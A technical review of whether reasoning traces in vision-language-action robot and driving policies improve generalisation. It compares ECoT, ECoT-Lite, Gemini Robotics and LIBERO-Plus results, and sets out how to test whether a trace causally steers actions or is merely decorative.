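# Reasoning in Robot Policies: Whether It Helps Generalisation, and How to Tell Causal Steps from Decorative Ones

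## Reasoning robot policies, and what makes a step causal or decorative

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Most VLA policies output actions directly, but some first generate text, such as a description of the scene or a short plan. This text is the policy's reasoning trace. The practice is called embodied reasoning or embodied chain of thought, after the step-by-step text that language models produce before an answer.

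Robotics researchers hope that a policy that reasons through an unfamiliar situation in words will handle it better than one that only reacts. They also hope that a person can read the reasoning trace, learn why the robot is about to do something, and correct it in time. These hopes need separate tests. The trace can explain an action only if the action depends on it, but practice at describing scenes could improve a policy even if its movements never draw on the descriptions.

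### From image to action

Researchers usually build a VLA policy from a vision-language model, which has learned to connect pictures with text from internet-scale data. They then fine-tune it on demonstrations, typically recordings of a robot under human remote control. Each recording pairs what the camera showed at each moment with the command the robot received, and the model is trained to predict that command. This method, called imitation learning, rewards the model only for reproducing the demonstrator's next move, not for finishing the task. Some driving policies also go through a later round of reinforcement learning that scores their own outputs.

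A language model outputs discrete tokens from its vocabulary, but a robot arm needs continuous numbers. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual fix, which is to divide each dimension of movement into 256 bins and assign each bin a token. OpenVLA, the open-source policy that paper builds on, outputs seven such tokens per step. Other policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before querying the policy again. DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter policy examined in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), outputs ten actions at a time. In driving, the action is a list of waypoints for the car to pass through over the next few seconds.

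The policy generates the trace after receiving its inputs and before producing an action. Given the instruction "turn on the stove", DeepThinkVLA generates a few sentences that place the stove at the right of the table, identify its knob as the part to manipulate, and end with the motion, "Turn the knob on the stove." The model then produces its ten actions from the image, the instruction and those sentences together. Ten simulation steps later, it generates a new trace. Other traces are much longer. The policy that Zawalski and colleagues used to introduce embodied chain of thought generates about 350 tokens per step, covering a plan, the current subtask, a direction of movement, the gripper's position in the image and the outline of each object.

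### Two routes from the image to the action

Let o be the observation, l the instruction, z the trace and a the action. A policy that reasons before it acts has the form

π(a, z | o, l) = π(z | o, l) · π(a | z, o, l)

The first factor generates a trace from the image o and the instruction. The second generates an action from the trace, the image and the instruction. Because o appears in both factors, the image can affect the action through the trace (the trace route) or independently of it (the direct route).

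The formula allows a policy to ignore its trace when choosing an action. If training ends with π(a | z, o, l) = π(a | o, l) for every possible z, the policy would still produce fluent and often accurate traces, but the robot would move the same way whatever they contained. Imitation training may not penalise this. Its objective is the logarithm of the product above, log π(z | o, l) + log π(a | z, o, l), so the first term scores the trace against a reference text and the second scores the action against the recorded action. If the image and instruction are enough to predict the recorded action, both terms can reach their best value even when the action does not depend on the trace. *ARC* (2026), which proposes a new format for robot reasoning traces, also notes that a model can meet its language objective and still predict its actions from vision.

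Traces may also be decorative because the policy derives the trace z from the observation o and the instruction l at run time, so z contains no information about the world that would be unavailable when predicting actions directly from o and l. The trace can still help by completing part of the task's reasoning before the policy chooses an action, such as identifying which of several objects is relevant. When the image makes that obvious, the trace has little to add.

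Training data can also make a policy more likely to use its reasoning. In the data that Zawalski and colleagues prepared, phrases like "move left" come from the arm's actual path over the next four time steps. Such a phrase is a strong clue to the action the policy has to predict, which should encourage the policy to use it. How much a trace affects the policy's actions therefore depends partly on what its annotators put in it.

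It is well established that VLA policies can ignore their instructions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, a blank instruction, and its performance on one set of pick-and-place tasks was largely unchanged. When they changed the requested object, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell nearly to zero, and the policies they tested tended to carry on with the original object. Although an instruction is not a reasoning trace, the failure has the same form, because the picture alone was enough during training and the text became redundant.

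Some designs settle the matter by construction. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, reverse the order of generation:

π(a, z | o, l) = π(a | o, l) · π(z | a, o, l)

When a policy chooses its action before it writes the reasoning trace, the trace can only explain the action after the fact. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) left the driving policy OmniDrive out of their experiments in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* because OmniDrive's planning component doesn't take the reasoning text as an input.

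At the opposite extreme, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define an ideal policy whose action depends only on the last stage of its trace. The image can then affect the action only through that text, which has to contain everything the action needs. But a sentence won't give the position of a stove knob to the millimetre. Working policies also condition the action on the image, so the trace may have no effect on the action.

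### Functional and faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves task performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. A policy's reasoning can have either property without the other.

| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | A fallen tree blocks the lane. The trace notes that the next lane is clear, and the car changes lane for that reason. Without the tree it would drive straight on. | A robot trained to produce traces picks out unfamiliar objects more often, but reaches for the same object when someone rewrites the trace. |
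| **Not functional** | The trace reports a speed bump that isn't there, and the car fails to move on because of it. | The trace calls for slowing down for a cyclist, and the car speeds up. |

The fallen tree is Foutter and colleagues' own illustration, and the robot beside it is hypothetical. The two failures in the bottom row closely resemble experimental results. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran NVIDIA's driving policy Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty simulated suburban road. The car got stuck in all four runs, and the traces mentioned obstacles that weren't there, such as speed bumps and animals. When the experimenters substituted a trace that called for acceleration, the car finished the route every time, which shows that the policy's actions depended on the text and that its own traces had made it drive worse. The cyclist comes from a test in which Foutter and colleagues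 edited hazards into real road images. One of the policies they had trained for path accuracy alone produced a trace about slowing down but a path that increased its speed.

Functionality is easier to measure than faithfulness, since one can compare the performance of policies with and without reasoning. Faithfulness depends on a process inside the network, which nobody can determine from the output. Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from experiments that answer a narrower question.

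### Causal and decorative traces

One can test whether a trace z is causal by replacing it with a different trace z′, keeping the image, the instruction and the model's weights fixed, and letting the policy generate its action again. The trace is causal if the action changes in the direction the new content implies, and decorative if its content can change without changing the action in any way the content explains. In an example from Foutter and colleagues, "turn right" replaces "lane keeping" in the trace. If the trace is causal, the new path bends to the right.

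Their own standard is stricter. It also requires that no leftover influence of the image steer the car back into its lane, which amounts to closing the direct route from image to action. The weaker definition suits existing policies better because it allows text and image to share control of the action in proportions that vary from scene to scene.

The word "decorative" comes from research on language models. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each step in a chain of thought by its causal contribution to the answer. On the benchmarks it covers, mainly in mathematics, only a small subset of steps influences the answer, and these are scattered among steps that don't. A robot's reasoning trace could be just as mixed, with an object's name affecting the arm's movement while the scene description around it has no effect. It is therefore safest to apply "causal" or "decorative" to a particular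 step under a particular edit.

Experiments on traces can ask three different questions, and it's easy to take an answer to one for an answer to another.

- **Does the presence of a trace matter?** Experimenters delete the text or put meaningless filler of the same length in its place.
- **Does its content matter?** They change the meaning and compare the effect with that of a paraphrase, because a model may react to any change of wording.
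- **Does the action move in the direction the content implies?** They check whether an edit from "left" to "right" sends the robot to the right. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) uses the term "actionability" for this, and notes that a corrected trace can be accurate while the action stays insensitive to it.

The questions can have different answers for the same policy. Nguyen and colleagues found a trace that made ORION, another driving policy, plan a shorter path ahead. The effect was practically unchanged when they shuffled the trace's words at random, which destroyed its meaning. The trace is therefore decorative by the definition above, even though ORION's path was sensitive to the text it received. Only the answer to the question about direction can show that a trace is causal.

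An easier check is to count how often the action matches the trace, without intervening. This agreement rate can catch obvious contradictions, but it can't establish causation. A pedestrian in the image can produce the word "pedestrian" through one computation and a braking manoeuvre through another, and the two will agree although neither influenced the other. ORION had the highest agreement of the three policies Nguyen and colleagues tested. Under Foutter and colleagues' strict formal definition, a faithful policy must produce consistent traces and actions, but a perfectly consistent policy can still compute its actions by a pathway that bypasses the trace.

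Low agreement can also be misleading. Alpamayo 1.5 scored lower than ORION even though edits to its text had strong effects in the expected direction. This was partly because its traces often still included instructions to decelerate when the car had already slowed to a crawl.

### What counts as unfamiliar

A policy generalises if it performs well in situations that differ from its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) situations. For a robot arm, the objects, their positions, the surrounding scene, or the wording or goal of the instruction may differ. Fei and colleagues also vary the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the lighting and the sensor noise. In driving, the main concern is events that are rare even in very large datasets, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way or a fire on the road.

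These shifts are not equally hard, and there's no reason to expect reasoning to help equally with all of them. In Fei and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of standard episodes and 92.4% of those with new background textures, but only 59.7% when the camera moved and 37.2% when the arm started from a different pose. A trace that identifies which items on a table are fruit could plausibly help with an unseen fruit, but it's harder to see how a sentence would help with a blurred image. We therefore learn little from a claim that reasoning improves generalisation unless we know which kind of shift it covers.

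### Test beds and measures

Much of the manipulation research uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, released with 130 household tasks and 50 human demonstrations of each. It has three suites of ten tasks (Spatial, Object and Goal) and a larger suite of 100, which splits into 90 short tasks, known as LIBERO-90, and ten longer ones, LIBERO-Long. Later papers generally treat Long as the fourth suite. Trinh and colleagues went through the task files of these four suites to establish what a policy needs language for:

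| Suite | Tasks | What language must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Put a bowl on a plate, always in the same scene | Which of two identical bowls |
| Object | Put one object in a basket, in ten scenes | Which object |
| Goal | Ten different goals in one scene | The goal itself |
| Long | Ten mostly multi-part goals in nine scenes | Little, because the scene fixes the task |

The table matters for interpreting any experiment on traces. If a trace has no effect on LIBERO-Long, the reason might only be that the image already identifies the task. In LIBERO-Goal, the same image is compatible with ten different goals. But the parse doesn't predict every result. When Fei and colleagues blanked the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's performance dropped significantly on Long, the suite where the instruction should matter least. They attribute this to a greater need for guidance in long tasks.

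Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that applies seven kinds of perturbation to LIBERO tasks. In *RoboSeed* (2026), one policy succeeds in 96.75% of standard LIBERO episodes and, without further training, 80.03% across the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. Zawalski and colleagues trained on BridgeData V2, a dataset of 60,000 real demonstrations on the WidowX robot arm. The driving simulator CARLA is especially useful for causal questions because an experimenter can rerun the same simulated world with one thing changed, while a real road yields only one outcome per episode. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses CARLA in this way.

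The usual score in manipulation is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot reaches the goal. In LIBERO the goal is a logical condition, such as the bowl being on the plate. The simulator checks this condition automatically, and a near miss counts as a failure.

Driving studies often use average displacement error (ADE). For two paths a and b with T waypoints each,

ADE(a, b) = (1/T) Σₖ ‖aₖ − bₖ‖

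which is the mean distance between corresponding points. When b is a human expert's path, as in Foutter and colleagues' evaluation, ADE measures error and lower is better. This is normally an open-loop score: the policy makes single predictions on recorded scenes, and its mistakes never change what it sees next. In a closed-loop test they do, so small errors can accumulate.

Manalu and colleagues instead use the same formula to measure how far an edit to the trace moves the car's path. Their b is the path the same policy produces with its own unedited trace, so a larger value means a larger shift, whether for better or worse. ADE also has no sign, so a path that shifts half a metre to the left after the trace changes to "turn right" gets the same value as one that shifts half a metre to the right. Testing direction therefore requires checking which way the path moved as well as how far.

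## Where reasoning has improved performance on unfamiliar tasks

One of the clearest positive results comes from the paper that introduced embodied chain of thought (ECoT). Zawalski and colleagues trained two versions of OpenVLA on the same robot demonstrations, one with reasoning traces and one without, and tested both on a real WidowX arm. Across two camera set-ups, the version with traces had a success rate 28 percentage points higher. Later papers also report gains, but few of their comparisons are as well matched.

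### How the ECoT policy learned to reason

An ECoT trace starts with the task and the plan and ends with the gripper's pixel position and a bounding box (a rectangle in the image) around each object. Zawalski and colleagues included these last two fields because a list of subtasks doesn't specify where the gripper and objects are.

Writing millions of traces by hand would have been impractical, so the team generated them with other models. Prismatic, a vision-language model, described each scene. Grounding DINO, an object detector, used the description and the instruction to draw the boxes. Two more vision models located the gripper, and a simple rule turned the arm's recorded path into movement phrases. Google's Gemini 1.0 then wrote the plan, the current subtask and a short justification for each step. The process took seven days and covered more than 2.5 million time steps.

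Gemini's prompt listed every movement in the episode and stated that the robot had completed the task, information the policy would never have at run time. The training traces are therefore explanations, written afterwards, of why a sensible operator might have moved the arm that way, which may not be how the actual operator decided.

### Gains on a real robot, by type of task

Each policy made 314 attempts, split between a camera view like the one in the training data and an unfamiliar view. The table gives success rates in per cent. The rows for the four task types are unweighted averages of the individual task scores, and the bottom row is the overall rate that Zawalski and colleagues report. "Plan only" is their "naive" version, which reasons about subtasks in words but leaves out the boxes and the gripper position.

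| Task type | OpenVLA, familiar view | Plan only, familiar view | ECoT, familiar view | OpenVLA, new view | Plan only, new view | ECoT, new view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 77 | 65 | 83 | 70 | 62 | 75 |
| Spatial relations | 21 | 41 | 51 | 21 | 53 | 56 |
| Unseen objects | 35 | 50 | 63 | 13 | 35 | 53 |
| Unfamiliar instructions | 32 | 38 | 68 | 10 | 29 | 81 |
| All attempts | 44 | 48 | 66 | 30 | 48 | 64 |

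On familiar tasks, the traces made little difference. ECoT led OpenVLA by about five points with either camera, and both policies dropped seven or eight points with the new view, so reasoning did little to reduce the drop from a change of viewpoint. The large gains came on tasks where the policy had to work out which object or place the instruction meant. When told to put "the edible object" in a bowl, OpenVLA succeeded in 25% of attempts with the familiar camera and ECoT in 88%.

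OpenVLA did better than ECoT on only one generalisation task, putting a mushroom in a tall cup. With the familiar camera, OpenVLA succeeded 80% of the time and ECoT 30%. The cup's height may be the reason, since bounding boxes and pixel positions don't record height directly. One of the corrections that operators later gave the ECoT policy was "the cup is tall".

The overall gaps are several times the standard errors, which are about four points. Scores for single tasks are much less certain. Many match a whole number of successes out of eight trials, such as 63% or 88%, so one more success would have added 12 or 13 points.

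Scale alone did not produce the same result. Zawalski and colleagues also tested RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter policy trained on ten additional robot datasets, and it succeeded in 47% of attempts with the familiar camera and 48% with the new one. It beat ECoT on unseen objects in the new view, averaging 65% to ECoT's 53%. RT-2-X was trained on internet images and text alongside its robot data, so broad exposure may substitute for reasoning traces when the difficulty is recognising an object. On unfamiliar instructions, it succeeded in less than 40% of attempts in both views.

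The plan-only policy helps show where the gain comes from. Planning in words added four points to OpenVLA's overall score with the familiar camera, about one standard error, and 18 points with the new view, so plans can help. But the full trace did much better than the plan alone on unfamiliar instructions. This is a little surprising, because verbal reasoning seems like it should be enough for those tasks. A likely explanation is that identifying the mushroom as the edible object only helps if the policy can also locate it.

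*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), which introduced the ERVLA policy, found a similar pattern on VLABench, a simulated benchmark that mostly tests generalisation. Plans alone slightly lowered the score from a 19.0% baseline, while movement descriptions added 4.1 points and paths given as image coordinates added 4.8.

ECoT's gain on instructions also depended on how the policy was trained. Zawalski and colleagues took an OpenVLA model already trained on 27 robot datasets and continued its training on a mix in which about 13% of the data had traces. In a further test of 106 attempts per policy, this model scored 54% overall, compared with 29% for the OpenVLA version without traces. But it averaged only 27% on the three instruction tasks, where the original ECoT policy averaged 81%.

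The same fine-tuned model did no better than OpenVLA in SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates real robot set-ups. There it controlled a different robot. Its traces contained more mistakes in the simulator than on real images of that robot, and a policy is unlikely to benefit from a wrong description of an unfamiliar scene.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

A comparison between policies can establish more about the effect of reasoning when fewer other things differ between them. If experimenters run one trained model with reasoning on and then off, the two conditions differ only in whether the model generates a reasoning trace. If they train two policies on the same demonstrations but add traces for only one, the performance gap also includes whatever that policy learned from training on the traces. If different teams built the models, the gap can also come from differences in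 architecture, pretraining, amount of data or tuning.

Few studies on real robots compare a model's performance with reasoning on and off, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) does. The model of the same name controls the two-armed ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid. With reasoning on, it writes out the next step and describes the motion before acting. The team alternated between the two conditions on the same robot, which reduces the effect of changes in lighting or hardware.

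Google DeepMind reports that switching thinking on produced a "sizable improvement" in the progress score on a benchmark of multi-step tasks. This score gives partial credit, so a robot that unzips a lunch bag but never puts the banana in scores 0.5. The report plots the gain but does not give its size in the text.

According to Google DeepMind, the trace helps by breaking one hard translation into two easier ones. The model first turns an instruction such as "sort the clothes" into a thought, such as moving the gripper left towards the clothes, and then turns that thought into motion. The first step draws on what the model learned from images and text, so the model has a simpler mapping to learn from robot data.

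However, this benchmark mainly tests whether the robot can follow long instructions in order. Most of its instructions combine several tasks, such as putting a stress ball, then a bag of gummy bears, then a pair of socks into a white bag, and the robot gets full marks only if it follows that order. Abstract requests like "pack all the gifts" are less common. The result is therefore good evidence that reasoning helps with long instructions, but weaker evidence that it helps with unfamiliar ones.

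Google DeepMind tested generalisation separately. The *Gemini Robotics 1.5* model page lists a progress score of 0.83 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.81 under visual changes, 0.76 for altered instructions, 0.70 for new tasks and 0.54 where the robot had to adapt its movements. None of these results compares the model with and without thinking. The accompanying ablation in the technical report instead tests the effect of training on data from several kinds of robot.

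The technical report also describes eight long tasks in out-of-distribution environments. The thinking policy alone made at most 44% progress on them. When a larger reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, broke the task down and gave the policy its instructions, progress was often close to 80%. When the team replaced this planner with the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept the same action model, planning failures rose from 9% to 25.5%.

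Better plans evidently led to better performance. But some tasks required the planner to search the web, so part of its contribution was information it could not have obtained by reasoning about the camera image.

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that the successor model lets robots "reason through every movement", but her announcement does not compare performance with and without reasoning, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning helps.

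### Reasoning policies against other models

Most of the recent evidence comes from comparing a new reasoning policy with models that other teams built, often on LIBERO-Plus. *Afford-VLA* (2026) describes the usual protocol, in which a policy trains on the original LIBERO demonstrations and is then tested on LIBERO-Plus's altered scenes without further training. The original LIBERO benchmark has become too easy to be informative. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reports 97.0% on it, and *When Reasoning Helps Action* moved its experiments on that policy to LIBERO-Plus because the original left too little room for improvement.

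On LIBERO-Plus, DeepThinkVLA succeeds in 79.0% of episodes, 17.4 percentage points more than Physical Intelligence's π0-FAST policy. Its lead is 23.5 points when the instruction changes, 23.4 when the camera moves and 20.0 when the image is noisy.

The content of the traces is unlikely to explain this pattern. A trace could help with a reworded instruction but would probably not help with a noisy image. Near-equal gains on such different shifts suggest that DeepThinkVLA is more robust in general, perhaps because of its training.

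The choice of baseline also affects the size of the gain, and even whether there is one. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists LIBERO-Plus scores of 84.6% for π0.5, a later Physical Intelligence model, and 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. Against these figures, DeepThinkVLA is 5.6 points behind π0.5 and 7.6 points ahead of OpenVLA-OFT. ERVLA reaches 86.9% without producing a reasoning trace at run time.

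Planning in language can make a policy robust to reworded instructions without making it robust to camera changes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* proposes w²VLA, a policy in which a high-level planner interprets the instruction before the part of the model that controls the arm receives anything, so rewording doesn't reach the controller. Camera changes still reach it, and they cut success by 78.8 percentage points, to 9.8%.

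Other results also suggest that reasoning helps, but they are harder to interpret. *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) reports a score of 81.2% for its reasoning policy in SimplerEnv, the simulator family in which ECoT had shown no benefit. The policy also scored higher than its baselines when the visuals, the robot's state, the language or the objects changed. *ACoT-VLA* (2026), whose intermediate steps are actions instead of text, reports smaller gains on LIBERO-Plus of 4.2 points with altered language and 3.2 points when the arm starts in a different pose.

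*Embodied-R1* (2025) tests its model on eight real tabletop tasks without training it on them, and credits the model's reasoning for its success. But the model reasons about where to point in an image, and separate control software moves the arm. A policy that outputs movements directly uses a different method of control, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The table below lists the gains that the sources report separately for each type of shift, with the best-controlled comparison first. The ECoT figures come from the averages in the earlier table, and the first three were measured with the familiar camera.

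| What was unfamiliar | Comparison | Source | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, multi-step instructions | Same weights, thinking on or off | Google DeepMind | "Sizable", shown only as a chart |
| Instructions | Same robot data, with or without traces | Zawalski and colleagues | +36 |
| Spatial relations | Same robot data, with or without traces | Zawalski and colleagues | +30 |
| Objects | Same robot data, with or without traces | Zawalski and colleagues | +28 |
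| Camera view, on familiar tasks | Same robot data, with or without traces | Zawalski and colleagues | +5 |
| Language | Different models | *DeepThinkVLA* | +23.5 |
| Camera view | Different models | *DeepThinkVLA* | +23.4 |
| Sensor noise | Different models | *DeepThinkVLA* | +20.0 |

The two camera results show why the type of comparison matters. With the same robot data, traces gave a five-point advantage under a new view, no more than under the familiar one. The advantage was more than four times as large in the comparison between different models. The benchmarks differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a good deal of the larger advantage probably comes from things other than reasoning.

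### What the labels teach

Even the ECoT comparison has a confound. The ECoT policy and OpenVLA share a base model and robot data, but only the ECoT policy also received labels from several other models. Zawalski and colleagues nevertheless write that the use of reasoning is the only difference between the two policies.

OpenVLA is trained only to predict the action, while the ECoT policy is also trained to reproduce the reasoning trace. Both objectives adjust the same weights, so learning to name objects, draw boxes around them and break tasks into parts can improve how the policy processes images, whether or not it later uses a trace.

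The trace adds no outside information at run time, but during training it contains much that the demonstrations don't. Suppose a demonstration shows an arm putting a carrot on a plate while a spoon and a towel lie nearby. OpenVLA is trained on the image, the instruction and the movement, and nothing in its training target depends on identifying the spoon. The ECoT policy is also trained to output the spoon's name and coordinates, because Grounding DINO detected it. Over 2.5 million time steps, this teaches the policy to detect objects in the robot's own scenes. That training could make it better at finding unfamiliar objects even if it never wrote a trace while acting.

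The plan-only policy can't settle the question, because removing the boxes from its traces also removed the detector's labels from its training. Another experiment by Zawalski and colleagues gives slight evidence against the idea that any extra supervision would be enough. When they added general image-and-text data to the training of an ECoT policy, it scored 56%, against 60% for the matching version without that data. But general images are a poor substitute for detailed labels of the robot's own workspace.

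A proper control would train a policy on the same labels and then have it act without writing a trace. The on-off comparison in Gemini Robotics 1.5 comes close, since both conditions use a model trained on the same data. But a model with little training in acting without thinking may do badly with thinking off for that reason alone, which would inflate the apparent benefit of thinking.

### Why a higher success rate doesn't show that the trace caused the action

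Lin and colleagues trained OpenVLA on 3,917 demonstrations with reasoning annotations and tested it on LIBERO-90. Without reasoning, it succeeded in 62.0% of attempts. Success rose to 67.1% when it wrote its reasoning before acting, and to 69.2% when it wrote its reasoning after choosing the action. In the second case the reasoning could not affect the action, so the gain must have come from training, and the smaller gain from reasoning first may not reflect a benefit of thinking before acting.

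LIBERO-90 does not test unfamiliar situations, and reasoning before acting might do better under harder distribution shifts. The result still shows that a higher score is not enough to infer that a policy's reasoning trace influences its actions.

Success on a short task may not require reasoning. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a policy on a real SO101 arm and found that it mostly replayed learned trajectories. Its failures when the target object was absent showed that it relied little on recognising the object. Such a policy can score well when objects are roughly where they were in training, and a reasoning trace naming the right object would make its behaviour look more deliberate than it was.

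In their correction experiment, Zawalski and colleagues got better evidence by changing the trace itself. They tested the ECoT policy on three of the hardest sets of tasks: putting the mushroom in the cup, picking up unfamiliar objects, and picking up something that isn't yellow. A person watching the robot could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the policy's trace to fit the remark, and the policy acted on the rewritten trace for the next five steps. Average success on these tasks rose from 32% without corrections to 80% with them.

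OpenVLA and RT-2-X received the same kind of help, but they had no trace to edit, so ChatGPT worked the remark into their instruction instead. Neither improved as much as ECoT. This suggests that the text in an ECoT trace can steer the arm, and does so more effectively than a revised instruction steers the other two policies.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the traces that the policy writes for itself. The person knew where the screwdriver was and when the robot was going wrong, so the rewritten trace contained information that the policy had failed to extract from the image. The experiment also did not test a misleading correction, or one that put the policy's own trace back unchanged, so it cannot separate the effect of the content from that of the interruption. Zawalski and colleagues observe that their policy's traces often correlate strongly with its actions, but warn that the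 policy could write one plan and carry out another.

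## How much of the benefit comes from training and how much from reasoning at run time

The ECoT comparison had no control policy that was trained on the same labels but acted without writing a trace. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested several such policies, collectively called ECoT-Lite, in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. In simulation, the best of them matched a policy that reasoned before every action. On a real robot, the trace-free policies kept only part of the gain.

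### Three explanations and the recipes that test them

Chen and colleagues consider three hypotheses about why traces help. The first is that learning to write traces improves the policy's internal representations, the patterns of activity that encode its inputs. The second is that traces act as a learning curriculum. Turning the phrase "move left" into a motor command is easy, so a policy could learn that first and then learn the harder mapping from image to command, instead of memorising the demonstrations. The third is that traces add computation. A policy that processes 300 extra tokens before acting does more computation per decision, whatever the tokens mean.

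Each hypothesis implies that one could remove a different part of the ECoT procedure and keep the benefit. In the table, "loss" is the error that training tries to reduce. A policy can read text that is excluded from the loss, but it doesn't learn to produce that text.

| Recipe | Input in training | What carries loss | Run time | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard policy | Image, instruction | Action | Action only | Baseline |
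| Full ECoT | Image, instruction | Trace and action | Trace, then action | Baseline |
| Reasoning pre-training | Image, instruction | Trace in a first stage, action in a second | Action only | Representations |
| Reasoning co-training | Image, instruction | Trace in half the examples, action in the other half | Action only | Representations |
| Reasoning dropout | Image, instruction | Action, plus whatever remains of a randomly shortened trace | Action only; trace optional | Representations |
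| Scaffolding | Image, instruction, randomly shortened trace | Action | Action only; no trace in the input | Curriculum |
| Thinking tokens | Image, instruction, 50 to 350 identical filler tokens | Action | Action only; filler stays in the input | Computation |

During training, reasoning dropout removes a random number of steps, from none to all, from each example's reasoning trace and places the rest before the action. Some examples end up with no trace, so the policy also practises predicting the action directly from the image. At run time, an experimenter can turn reasoning off by starting the policy's output at the marker that introduces the action, or turn it on by starting at the marker for reasoning.

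Scaffolding works the same way, except that the policy isn't trained to predict the trace. In co-training, the policy learns to write traces, but no training example contains both a trace and an action, so the policy can't use the text to predict actions even during training.

### In simulation, writing the trace added almost nothing

The simulated tests ran MiniVLA, a one-billion-parameter relative of OpenVLA that outputs ten actions at a time, on the LIBERO-90 benchmark. Chen and colleagues also built two harder versions of the benchmark. In the first, they made each relevant object's starting area 1.2 times as wide and as long, and placed at least one object in the added space. In the second, they kept those changes and added one or two irrelevant objects. Each condition ran for 13,500 episodes, 121,500 in all. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the averages have standard errors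 of about 0.4 points.

| Recipe | Standard tasks | Objects moved | Objects moved, clutter added | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ECoT | 90.8 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| Reasoning dropout | 89.4 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 76.4 |
| Reasoning pre-training | 87.1 | 67.6 | 63.9 | 72.8 |
| Scaffolding | 84.1 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 70.3 |
| Reasoning co-training | 84.2 | 63.1 | 60.5 | 69.3 |
| Standard policy | 82.0 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 67.4 |
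| 100 thinking tokens | 79.5 | 58.3 | 54.0 | 63.9 |

Full ECoT and reasoning dropout both score about 90% on the standard tasks, even though the dropout policy generated no reasoning before acting. Nearly all of the benefit on this benchmark therefore came from training. This is consistent with the gain Lin and colleagues found in a policy that generated explanations only after acting.

The policy seems to benefit most when it learns to write a trace and to predict the action from that trace in the same example. Of the two weaker recipes, scaffolding, which puts traces in the input without computing a loss on them, added 2.9 points to the standard policy's average, and co-training, which teaches the policy to write traces in separate examples, added 1.9. Dropout, which combines the two, added 9.0 points, nearly twice the sum of their gains.

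Pre-training added 5.4 points with the same labels as co-training. Chen and colleagues suspect that a co-trained policy settles on a poor mapping from images to actions before the reasoning labels have improved its representations. A pre-trained policy can't do that, because at first it learns only from reasoning traces. This remains a guess, since they didn't look inside the networks to check. The pre-trained policy also had 300,000 training steps, compared with 200,000 for the others, but the extra steps probably don't explain the gain, because some of the policies did almost as well after 100,000.

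Thinking tokens lowered average success by about four points, and 200 or 300 of them did no better than 100. This counts against the idea that extra computation alone helps robots, but the control is imperfect. When a policy writes a trace, each token becomes an input to the next, so the policy can record an intermediate result, such as an object's position, and build on it. The thinking tokens were identical full stops, which can't carry results forward in this way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment matches the number of tokens but not the kind of computation, and they ran it only on the small MiniVLA.

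Reasoning traces raised success by about the same amount on all versions of the benchmark, including the harder ones that test generalisation. Full ECoT led the standard policy by 8.8 points on the standard tasks and by 9.3 with moved objects and clutter. Both policies lost about 23 points between the easiest version and the hardest.

### On a real robot, the traces themselves mattered

Chen and colleagues tested OpenVLA, trained on BridgeData V2, on a real WidowX arm, with 444 attempts split between four policies. The table shows success rates in per cent, both overall and for the tasks where the differences between policies were most informative.

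| Task | Full ECoT | Pre-training | Dropout | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 77.5 | 69.4 | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Put a carrot or mushroom on a raised target | 58.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| Reach for the ketchup, wrench or mallet | 66.7 | 0 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| Put the watermelon on the towel | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 0 |
| Place a mushroom or carrot left or right of the other | 75.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.5 |

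For the dropout column, Chen and colleagues ran the original ECoT policy with its traces switched off. Despite the column's name, they did not train a new policy. The original had already learned to act without a trace, because many time steps in the data that Zawalski and colleagues released have none. Comparing full ECoT with dropout therefore tests one trained model with and without traces. Google DeepMind reported this kind of test only as a chart. Writing the trace raised success by 17.1 points, nearly three standard errors.

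Full ECoT led the standard policy by 27 points. With the traces off, the lead fell to about ten points, but with pre-training, a policy that never wrote a trace while acting still led by 19. Run-time reasoning therefore contributes 17 points in this model, or eight compared with the best trace-free recipe. The pre-training score is uncertain. It is eight points below full ECoT and nine above dropout, and with so few attempts, both gaps are less than one and a half standard errors.

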